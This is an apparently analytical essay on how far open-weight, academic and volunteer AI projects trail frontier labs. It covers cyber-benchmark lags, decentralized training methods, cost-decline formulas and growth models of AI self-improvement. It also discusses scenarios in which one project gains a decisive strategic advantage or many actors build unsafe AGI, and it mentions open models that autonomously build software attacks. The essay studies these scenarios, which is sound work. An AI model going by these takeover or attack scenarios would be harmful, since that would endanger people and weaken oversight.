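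Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was the best open model on Epoch AI's separate cyber index in October 2026. It scored as well as closed models had six to seven months before, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe a similar gap in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They report that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on software without human help, as Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it about five months earlier.

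In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* contrasts this with the strong results of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released ten weeks later, which it takes as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But Moonshot published no cyber results for K3, and the model's weak performance in the later government tests suggests that the low end of Amodei's range, six months, was about right.

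### Does the gap close after every breakthrough?

The gap between open and closed models may widen and narrow in a cycle that an average lag doesn't show. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divide the history of language models into three eras. In the first, developers mainly made models larger. In the second, they trained models to reason at length before answering, and in the third, they built agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. At the start of each era, a closed laboratory finds a new method and jumps ahead, then other developers work out what it did and catch up.

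Cloutier and colleagues compared open and closed models on four benchmarks for each era, setting the era's best score on each benchmark to 100 and averaging the results. In the first era, Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models did not close that gap until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The reasoning era began with o1-preview. R1 was 12 points behind, and an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, after 8.5 months. In the agent era, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The researchers conclude that the time open models take to catch up halves with each new era.

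The cycle is plausible and fits how laboratories copy one another. The halving is less certain, because three eras give only two comparisons, and the second depends on which model is counted as the first of the agent era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on these benchmarks, and open models took six months to pass it, about 70% of the time they took in the previous era. The method also measures how long open models take to match the first model of an era, and by then closed laboratories have usually released a better one.

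Moonshot announced its open model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 37 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and it scored higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's benchmarks for agents. By that measure, open models would have almost completely caught up, but Cloutier and colleagues say they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

Other measurements give different lags for K3. scaling01 found it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. The blog post *How far do open weights trail the frontier* reports a similar discrepancy, in which the lag seems to collapse on the Artificial Analysis index but a graph based on ECI looks quite different. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and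 short coding problems. So K3 had nearly caught up in the skills that developers were competing over at the time, but was several months behind overall.

The closed laboratories then moved ahead again. Fable 5.2 reached an ECI of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5 had scored about 160 in June, so the gain was about 14 points in five months, faster than the 2 points a month implied by Epoch AI's spring figures.

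Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December it was 93 days behind the closed frontier, while Amazon's Ergo, another open model, was 177 days behind. The lag was longer on cyberattacks. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it performed about as well on three new simulated networks as a closed model from June, which makes the lag about four months, or five counting from the release of its weights. AISI thinks the gap has "broadly held" since July.

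These results support the cycle better than they support a halving of the lag. Open models keep matching what closed laboratories achieved a few months earlier, including the sudden jump in hacking ability in spring 2026, but the lag was about the same at the end of the year as at the beginning.

### Why the true gap is probably larger

All these studies date a closed model from its release or public announcement, but laboratories have their models for some time before that. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that if Mythos Preview finished training in mid-February, 114 days passed before Anthropic released Fable 5, a related model. For GPT-4, the delay was 218 days.

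Followers also test their models before release, so the real lag is the public lag plus the leader's delay, minus the follower's delay. If the public lag is four months, the leader waits 114 days and the follower waits one month, the follower is really almost seven months behind. Delays like this have existed since GPT-4, so they don't explain why open models seem to be catching up faster. But they do make the public lag shorter than the time a second laboratory takes to match the first.

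Some models never get a public score. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the gap tends to be too low because leading laboratories do not always release their best models. In July, scaling01 suspected that K3 looked so good partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models. The best closed models improved sharply that autumn, which fits this suspicion, but the laboratories may have finished those models after July.

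Developers can also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for K3, 24 of which tested vision or agent tasks. None tested hacking, dangerous biology or the handling of very long texts. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35. Mozilla found Fable 5 ahead of K3 by 92 Elo points in expert professional work. Under the usual Elo formula, Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

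A follower whose model needs more hardware to do the same work can run fewer copies, even if each copy is equally capable. scaling01 notes that K3 needs more computation to reason through a problem than its American competitors, and that the usual lag figures ignore this. In the hacking tests, however, a long run on AISI's networks cost about $46 at advertised prices with the open model GLM-5.2, and $85 with the closed models it was compared against. A low price may reflect a thin profit margin as well as an efficient model, so neither comparison is enough to tell how many copies a follower could run.

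Distillation makes the lag depend partly on whether the leader lets outsiders use its best model. scaling01 proposes testing how much distillation contributes to the present catch-up by checking whether Chinese models are especially weak at hacking and weapons tasks. Closed laboratories block many answers on those subjects, so distillation should transfer those skills less well than others. Such a weakness would make distillation a likely explanation for the models' strength in other areas.

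GLM-5.2 fits this. In Z.ai's own results, it came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on many coding benchmarks, but it only matched the older Opus 4.5 on AISI's networks. scaling01 acknowledges that training aimed at the coding benchmarks would have had the same effect. GLM-5.3's lag of six to seven months on hacking is also no longer than the lags on the stricter tests of general ability, so the weakness at hacking is not very pronounced.

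### What "at once" would mean

These lags are short in calendar time. The longest lag Epoch AI measured between American and Chinese models was 14 months, and most were well under a year. If superintelligence arrived at the pace of recent progress and developers kept releasing models as they do now, an open model would probably match the first superintelligence within about a year. This is the best evidence for the open version of a multipolar takeoff, but it covers only the best open models, and small groups that can't run those models are further behind. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics processor match the frontier within a year.

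The same evidence suggests that a contest between companies is at least as likely. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol 30 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, and GPT-6 Astra was only five ECI points below Fable 5.2. During the agent era the two companies have released a model every 51 days on average, according to Cloutier and colleagues. An open model that is four months behind is therefore two or three releases behind. By the time an open model reached superintelligence, several closed models might already have done so.

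Today's capability gap may not hold through a takeoff, because the same lag in months means a larger gap when progress is faster. In the spring of 2026, four months of progress added 8 ECI points. If AI made the leader's research five times as fast, a four-month lead would be 40 points. That is most of the distance between GPT-4, which scored about 126, and Fable 5.2. A follower with a good open model could use it to speed up its own research, so whether a small lead grows depends on whose research speeds up more.

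Takeoff would also probably start with some new method, and SemiAnalysis argues that the gap is widest when a new method first appears. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the latest jumps in hacking ability. Open models matched at least some of those jumps within months. But a laboratory that used a new method only internally would give followers much less to copy, and followers with far smaller computing budgets might not be able to use the method even if they understood it.

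The lag could also shrink if an employee leaked the leader's weights, or if a follower's AI became good enough to work out the leader's methods from small hints. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether the lag was growing or shrinking, because every method of measuring it requires a score for the leader's best model. If the leader stopped releasing its models, open models would seem to catch up even though the leader's unreleased models had kept improving.

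## Whether universities and volunteer projects could build a superintelligence

Commercial companies make almost all the open models that trail the leaders by only a few months. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. Mozilla reports that seven of those eight were Chinese. Some American companies release large open models too. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) announced one with 975 billion parameters, which the company had trained from scratch.

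Universities and public bodies train models on donated or publicly owned hardware, and volunteers pool their own machines over the internet. So far their models have been much weaker than those of AI companies, though these groups often publish far more about how they made theirs.

### What universities and non-profits have built

The most ambitious academic project with a published computing budget is Marin, which David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford University in 2024. Marin's full-time engineers now work for a non-profit called Open Athena. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that their number grew from one to ten in about a year. Marin publishes its weights, code and data recipe, and anyone can watch its largest training runs live.

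In October 2026 Marin released Snowball, a model with 67 billion parameters. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, so it is even further behind the best closed models.

Marin's largest model has 535 billion parameters and finished its initial training on 5 November 2026. The family foundation of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, donated the computing power (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). The team had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips from mid-July and wanted the best model it could get by December. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes how this deadline made the team cautious. Two earlier runs had ended within 1% of their predicted error, so a design that differed much from those runs needed a clear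 advantage to be worth the risk.

Marin's engineers clearly know how to train a large model, but they lack the hardware to try risky ideas at full scale. The four small test models they trained to check the design used only about 1% as much computation as the final run, while Epoch AI finds that leading laboratories spend most of their computing budgets on experiments. Feuer also notes that very little good public data exists for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produces much of a modern model's skill. Other new laboratories buy such data privately and hire large engineering teams.

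Ai2, a non-profit research institute, is similarly open. It released *Olmo 3* in November 2025 with its whole training process and tools for tracing the model back to its training data. Epoch AI reports that the model beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, partly because of distillation. A year later, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presented five models with at most 2.7 billion parameters, for researchers with little hardware who study how models learn. The Swiss consortium that published its national model in full had public supercomputers, which are the most likely way for a university project to get more computing power without a wealthy donor.

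### The gap in computing power

A common rule of thumb puts the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a language model at 6 × N × D. N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training. The rule gives these figures for four open models from 2026, two of which people trained together over the internet:

| Model | Who trained it | N | D | Operations |
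|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | A company | 41 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Marin 535B | A non-profit that began at a university | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Covenant-72B | Contributors with data-center hardware | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B | Contributors with mostly consumer hardware | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 |

*535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, gives a slightly higher planned total for Marin, 2.7 × 10^24. Either figure is about two thirds of what DeepSeek used for R1, which came out almost two years earlier.

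The gap to the largest closed models is much wider. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest models trained over the internet used a thousandth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4, which implies roughly 6 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4. That is more than 200 times Marin's run. Grok 4 was released in July 2025, and if the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year, as they had until then, those of late 2026 are around two thousand times the size of Marin's.

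The gap in money is similar. Cruz's *Orion-100B* puts the rent for eight B200 chips, which are closely related to Marin's, at about $50 an hour. At that price, 768 chips for 80 days would cost about $9 million. Epoch AI expected in April 2026 that leading laboratories would soon have data centers costing tens of billions of dollars each.

Companies that release open models fall between academic or volunteer projects and the leading labs. MiniMax and Zhipu AI together spent a tenth as much on computing as Anthropic, and an even smaller fraction of what OpenAI spent. If copying and distillation probably can't close a tenfold gap, as Epoch AI argues, they are very unlikely to close a thousandfold one.

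Export rules could widen the gap for the Chinese companies. American controls limit which chips they can buy, but overseas data centers let them use Nvidia chips without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Universities elsewhere that build on Moonshot's weights would then have to wait longer for new ones. However, Epoch AI points out that Chinese companies might smuggle chips and China may eventually make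 enough of its own.

### Training over the internet

Volunteers who pool their machines don't need a donor or a data center. Governments would also find them harder to regulate, because many proposals for monitoring AI assume that training happens in a few large buildings. The main technical obstacle is the speed of the connections between their machines.

In a data center, thousands of chips train one model together. Each chip works through its own batch of text and computes a gradient, a list of how much to change each parameter to improve the model's predictions. The chips then average their gradients, make the same changes and start on the next batch. A gradient contains one number for every parameter in the model, so the chips exchange a huge amount of data at every step. An ordinary home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI calculates that exchanging one update at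 that speed would take eight days for a model the size of DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters). Training needs about 235,000 updates, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

The contributors therefore have to exchange data less often and send less of it each time. Covenant-72B, the largest completed run of this kind as of March 2026, did both. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a cycle that works like this:

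1. Every contributor starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone for 30 steps, which takes 20 minutes.
2. The contributor's software works out how far each parameter has moved. It divides these changes into blocks of 4,096 and keeps only the 64 largest in each block.
3. It sends each of these as a 2-bit number, plus 12 bits for its position in the block. A block then takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times less. The software saves what it didn't send and adds it to the next round's changes.
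4. A validator checks samples of the contributions to see whether they improve the model's predictions, and rejects faulty or copied work.
5. Everyone downloads the accepted changes and averages them, so that all the copies match again.

The exchange takes about 70 seconds, so the machines spend about 94% of their time computing. On standard tests, the finished model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes it as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit dated for 2026.

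Training Covenant-72B was open to anyone, but few people could join because each contributor had to hold the whole model and needed at least eight B200 chips. An average of 17 contributors took part in each round. At Cruz's price, renting their hardware for the roughly 80 days implied by the token count would have cost less than $2 million.

Splitting the model itself lets smaller machines take part. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, into seven stages. Each machine held one stage, did its part of the calculation and sent the compressed result to a machine holding the next stage. The run used 330 machines over 40 days, most of them with consumer graphics processors, and machines joined and left throughout. The system got 63% as much training out of its hardware as a data center would have. In an earlier run, Pluralis,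 the company behind the system, trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on more than 1,700 consumer processors.

This method suits large models fairly well because doubling a model's width quadruples the computation in each stage but only doubles the data that machines pass on. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, used it to train Orion-100B, a 100-billion-parameter model, on 48 rented chips in five American data centers, but stopped after two days because of the cost. At about 9,000 tokens a second, the system would have needed almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did. The run therefore shows that the method works at this size, but not that volunteers can afford to finish training such a model.

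Epoch AI estimates that AI training runs conducted over the internet have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. At that rate, they would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years, but past projects suggest growth will slow before then. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins on home computers. At its peak, it could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. The Bitcoin network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could have paid for a frontier model in late 2025. But Bitcoin miners earn money from their machines, so an AI project on that scale would probably have to pay its contributors too.

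Pluralis hopes to let contributors keep control of a model and share the revenue from it by never giving any participant the complete weights. A superintelligence trained this way might have thousands of owners but exist only as one shared system. It would add one power to a multipolar world, while a published model could add thousands.

Volunteers are better suited to reinforcement learning. Most of the work is running the model to produce many attempts at a problem, which machines can do separately, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. More than 800 machines contributed to one such run, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2. If this kind of training becomes more important, slow connections will matter less. But large companies can use the same methods to link their own sites, so better methods wouldn't necessarily help volunteers catch up. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve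 AI's power problem?* considers a ten-gigawatt training run across linked sites.

### How long a poorer project takes to follow

A project with a small budget can wait until training gets cheaper. If the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of r each year, a project with 1/k of the leader's budget can afford that level ln(k) / ln(r) years after the leader. If the cost falls threefold a year, the delay is about 6.3 years for a project with a thousandth of the leader's budget.

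The right value of r is uncertain. Mozilla found that the lowest price of running a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or about threefold a year. But the price of running a model may fall faster or slower than the cost of training one. The price also depends on profit margins, and DeepSeek more than doubled some of its prices in August 2026.

Marin's experience suggests that the computation needed for training can fall faster. Hall reports that in about a year the team developed a new design that trained 3.6 times as efficiently in practice as its previous recipe. Snowball's base model beat Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model with a tenth of the computation. But Marin was partly catching up with methods others already used, so a tenfold fall every year is probably too optimistic for the whole field.

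| Yearly fall in cost | Delay with 1/10 of the leader's budget | With 1/1,000 | With 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 3.6-fold | 1.8 years | 5.4 years | 10.8 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 3.0 years | 6.0 years |

Copying shortens these delays. Suppose distillation lets a follower use a fifth of the computation, in line with Epoch AI's rough estimate of a severalfold saving. If costs fall threefold each year, a project with a thousandth of the leader's budget then follows after 4.8 years instead of 6.3, and a company with a tenth of the budget follows after less than eight months instead of two years. The latter delay is close to the average lag of Chinese models, though this may be a coincidence.

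The formula also assumes that the follower's budget stays the same. If volunteers kept increasing their computing power twentyfold a year while costs fell threefold a year, they would close a thousandfold gap in about 20 months. But Covenant-72B arrived 32 months after Llama 2, which was not the best model even when it came out. A delay that long would leave the first superintelligence without volunteer-built rivals for years, unless somebody published a system for volunteers to start from.

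### Running a model and training one

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Epoch AI found a one-year lag for models on home computers, but large organizations generally train these small models, often with the help of bigger ones. The lag therefore measures how soon people can use an ability at home if somebody else trains a small model and gives it away, not how far hobbyists are behind the leading laboratories. Epoch AI also based the finding on benchmarks, and it doubts that a distilled model could be a hundred times smaller than the original and keep all of its abilities.

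A university that couldn't train a superintelligence might still be able to run one. Marin's 768 chips could probably run several copies of any current open model. If a company released a superintelligence of similar size, many universities could have it within days. But a university with a thousandth of the leader's hardware could run only about a thousandth as many copies of the same model, and it would have to divide them between research, defense and other work.

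### A cheap final insight

All these estimates assume that progress depends mainly on hardware. Bostrom contrasts this with progress that depends on ideas. Computing power is spread fairly widely, people can buy it, and governments can control it to some extent. A breakthrough in algorithms depends more on luck and can happen in one place. He thinks a single company or small group is more likely to find a decisive algorithm than to gain a similar advantage by owning most of the world's computers.

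If the last thing needed for superintelligence were an idea that made training a thousand times cheaper, a project like Marin could suddenly train what only the leaders can train today. Savings of this size occur in narrow fields. Open Athena reports that a genetics model with one billion parameters, built on Marin's platform, rivals the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 but took about 1,980 times less computation to train. Small projects may also have more reason to look for such ideas, because they can't just buy more chips and they lose less when an experiment fails.

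The history of language models is less encouraging for universities and volunteer projects. Google and OpenAI, which had the most computing power, developed the modern transformer-based language model, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and reasoning models. Some ideas also help large projects more than small ones. Epoch AI's example is the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computation. Finding out whether an idea works at scale also often takes a lot of hardware.

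Even if a small group did find the idea, the result might not be multipolar. A group that kept the idea secret might take control. If it published the idea, the leading laboratories could use it too, with a thousand times the hardware. Publishing would most easily lead to many superintelligences if the idea made it possible to train one with very little computing power, and extra hardware added little beyond that.

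### When very many people can build one

Bergal, writing for AI Impacts, describes a more dangerous version of this scenario, in which very many people can build unsafe AGI (AI with roughly human-level general ability) before anyone can build a safe one. Large organizations make most of the progress at the frontier, but smaller teams are close behind and reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources. Bergal doubts that the large organizations could keep their software secret from determined and well-funded opponents, and expects them to stay fairly open to attract researchers. If individuals then get much more computing power, and unsafe AGI is much easier to build than safe AGI, the world could suddenly become very vulnerable. In a related scenario, safe AGI comes first but can't protect people against the unsafe systems that soon follow.

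Progress by Marin and in training over the internet supports the claim that small teams can reproduce older results cheaply. The claim about individuals is harder to defend for training from scratch. If costs fell threefold a year, someone with $10,000 could reproduce the result of a $10 billion project about 12 years later. By then, the leading laboratories might well have learned to build a safe system, or governments might have restricted hardware.

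A published model would remove most of this delay, because an individual would only have to run it or retrain it slightly. Bergal's scenario is therefore most plausible if a well-funded developer releases a system that is nearly capable enough to be dangerous and the remaining improvements are cheap.

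## Whether a small lead grows during self-improvement

A group that builds on a released model starts some months behind the leader. If AI improves slowly, a follower four months behind has a slightly worse system. If self-improvement is fast enough, the leader may reach superintelligence while the follower's system is still about as good as a human researcher.

### A simple growth model

Let A be the ability of a project's AI, and suppose that it grows at the rate

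dA/dt = k × A^p

The constant k sets the overall pace and reflects factors that stay the same as the AI improves, such as the project's hardware. The exponent p measures how strongly ability feeds back into further progress. At p = 0, a better AI doesn't speed up research, and ability rises at a constant rate. At p = 1, an AI that is twice as able makes twice as much progress per month, which gives exponential growth. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

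A more able AI does more research, which raises p, but ideas get harder to find once researchers have used the easy ones, which lowers it. If research gets harder exactly as fast as the AI gets better at it, the two effects cancel and p is 0.

Now suppose that a follower has the same resources and repeats the leader's path after a fixed lag. The lag in months never changes, but the ratio between the two abilities can:

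- If p is below 1, the ratio shrinks towards 1.
- If p equals 1, the ratio stays constant at 2^(lag / doubling time).
- If p is above 1, the ratio grows without limit.

With p = 1 and a doubling time of 12 months, a four-month lag gives a ratio of 2^(4/12), or about 1.26. With a doubling time of one month, the same lag gives 2^4 = 16.

For p = 2, let the leader start at A = 1 with k = 1/12 per month. Its ability after t months is 12/(12 − t), which becomes infinite at month 12. A follower that starts at A = 1 four months later has 12/(16 − t). The ratio is (16 − t)/(12 − t), so it is about 1.7 at month 6 and 5 at month 11. The table compares three values of p, with the same k and the same four-month lag:

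| | Ratio at month 4 | At month 6 | At month 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| p = 1 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| p = 2 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 5.00 |

Growth can't continue to infinity, so p can only stay above 1 for a while. Eventually the leader hits a limit, such as the supply of chips, and slows down. The follower then catches up in relative terms, and if both hit the same limit they end up equal. A high p therefore puts the leader far ahead for a limited time, and the outcome depends on what it can do to its rivals in that time.

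The value of p also depends on the units of A. In ordinary times, the best ECI score rises by a similar number of points each month. If we measure ability by the score itself, p is 0. If we measure it by the amount of useful work an AI can do, and each extra point multiplies that amount, p is 1. The second case fits better with METR's measurements, in which the length of tasks AIs can complete doubles at fairly regular intervals.

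### Unequal hardware and spillovers

An open project usually has less hardware than the leader, so it can't simply repeat the leader's path. Suppose p is 1, the leader doubles its ability every six months, and a follower with half the hardware needs 12 months. Even if the two start level, the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's doubles every year.

Copying can stop a small lead from growing. Suppose a company uses Model 1 to build Model 2, and Model 2 to build Model 3. When it sells access to Model 3, a rival can use it to build Model 4. The rival avoids the cost of developing Models 2 and 3, and might finish Model 4 first. This is a reason to doubt the common claim that self-improvement would lock in the leader's advantage.

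In the growth model, a follower like this does its research with the ability the leader had d months ago, where d is the delay before release. The ratio then levels off at the ratio of the two projects' hardware times 2^(d / the leader's doubling time). In the example above, a four-month delay gives a ratio of about 3.2 and a one-year delay gives 8. If the leader never releases anything, the ratio grows without limit.

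One objection to the fast-follower argument is that leaders will keep their best models to themselves. A company could use its strongest model only for its own research and sell a weaker model, several narrow ones, or just finished products. If AI research takes a lot of computation, the company could also limit how much computation outsiders can run. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of its models to make them harder to copy. But withholding its best model costs a company sales, and a theft of the weights would cut d to almost nothing. The fast-follower argument is strong while companies compete for customers, and gets weaker if one of them decides that a research lead is worth more than revenue.

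Even if no model leaks, ideas spread through papers, gossip and job moves. Suppose these give the follower a share s of the remaining gap each month. With p = 1 and equal hardware, the relative gap (the gap as a fraction of the leader's ability) shrinks by about s a month, however fast both projects grow. If s is 10%, the relative gap halves in seven months. Leaks at this rate would close about 90% of it in a two-year takeoff, but only about 10% in a one-month takeoff. With p = 2, the relative gap starts to widen again once the follower's own research raises its ability by more than s a month.

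Followers have recently gained a great deal from leaders' earlier work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. An older study, which mostly covered the initial training of models up to 2023, found a fall of about threefold a year. At the newer rates, a project with a thousandth of the leader's budget would reach the leader's current ability in 1.7 to 2.5 years, compared with 6.3 years at the older rate. Some of the efficient models behind the newer estimate probably learned from the outputs of stronger ones, so it is better evidence of how quickly followers can catch up when they can copy than when they work alone.

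### Takeoff speed and the single winner

Bostrom's case for a single winner depends on how the lag between projects compares with the length of the takeoff. In Grace's summary of his chapter, a faster takeoff leaves a wider gap between the leading project and the next one. If a takeoff lasts days and the nearest follower is months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, many projects go through it together. A takeoff of months or years could produce either outcome. Bostrom adds that a follower may lose badly even if it begins before the leader has finished. If the takeoff accelerates, a project that started just behind can be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence, as in the p = 2 row of the table.

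Bostrom tabulated past technology races, mostly for bombs and space flight, to judge how long the lag might be. The leaders were usually a few months to a few years ahead. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik. The lags between AI developers in 2026 are at the short end of this range. The table is a good guide to how soon rivals appear but a poor guide to how much advantage a lead gives, since an atomic bomb doesn't help to design the next one.

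Bostrom also thought that a group closely watching the leader might need months to switch to the leader's approach, long enough for the leader to complete a fast takeoff. A member of Grace's reading group objected that anyone with access to the leader's code could just run it. Another member replied that the code might be written for different hardware, and that the group might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost. Published weights remove much of this delay, because groups that already run one open model can switch to a better one within days if they have the hardware.

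Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, took the opposing view in a guest contribution to Grace's post. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group with an advantage still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its size. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. That figure is out of date because leading AI companies are no longer small. By the same calculation, a company that spends $100 billion a year would need a hundredfold increase.

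### Kokotajlo's argument and its retraction

Hanson and Christiano both assumed that one project can dominate only if it innovates faster than the rest of the world combined. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argued that a project could dominate without doing so. He accepted Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, yet he still gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

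His argument went like this:

1. During the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. One warship of a new type could often defeat a whole fleet of the old type, and the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.
3. Technology projects often have leads of about this length.
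4. A project can keep its lead by hoarding its discoveries. It can use its own secrets and everything that others publish, while its rivals can use only their own secrets and what is public. The leader therefore has more ideas to work with than any other single project and pulls further ahead, although the others combined discover more.

Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks to become 10 to 100 times more frequent, because spies and employees would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also thought a company could survive for years without selling its discoveries, as DeepMind was then doing with its parent company's money.

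Some steps in the argument are weaker than others. A Germany sent back to 1910 would have lost the trade that supplied its army, and might have run out of fuel before it conquered anyone. A project that sells nothing would also fall behind in hardware if its rivals' incomes were growing at takeoff speed. But a company can sell the use of an AI without revealing how it works, which is how the leading laboratories make their money today.

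Kokotajlo himself found a worse problem, writing in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a "big mistake" by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that nobody else has, and its rivals discover 100 ideas a year. The rivals need three years to catch up, but less than four months if everybody works ten times as fast. To keep a three-year lead at that speed, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

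He compared two identical projects to two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a project makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

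The correction is right, and it brings the argument close to the growth model above, where a leader gains from a general acceleration only if p is above 1. When a commenter asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas, Kokotajlo answered "maybe". If it does, a faster world doesn't by itself bring the leader closer to dominance. In the example, a 30-year lead at the old pace and a three-year lead at the new pace both equal 3,000 ideas, so a leader who is 300 ideas ahead is equally far from either.

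Kokotajlo's retraction applies most strongly to projects that share most of their research, as universities and open-source projects do, and less to a company that makes most of its progress in secret. He still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably dominate.

### How many rounds of improvement fit into a lead

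The growth equation treats progress as continuous, but a developer gets a new model only after training it. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A leader four months ahead is therefore about one training run ahead. If each new model is 1.5 times as able as the last, the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's stays near 1.5. A ratio of 16 would require every run to produce a model 16 times as able as the last.

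Early accounts of an intelligence explosion didn't have this problem because the AI they described thought at the clock speed of a processor and rewrote itself in hours or less. Today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens a second, and larger models are slower. The other steps in self-improvement are slower still. Developers have to wait for experiments to finish, and new chips and power stations take years to build, however good the AI that designs them.

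Some improvements don't need a new training run, though. Developers can change the software around a model in days, or continue training an existing model on new tasks. A future AI might also learn new skills as it works, as people do. If these improvements compounded at 10% a week, a four-month lead (about 17 weeks) would give a ratio of about 5. It isn't clear how long such gains could continue without a new base model. Still, long training runs are a good reason to expect small ratios only while developers build AI the way they do now.

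### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models. This share doesn't translate directly into research speed. If Claude's share took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true speed-up could be larger.

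In the most thorough outside study, METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

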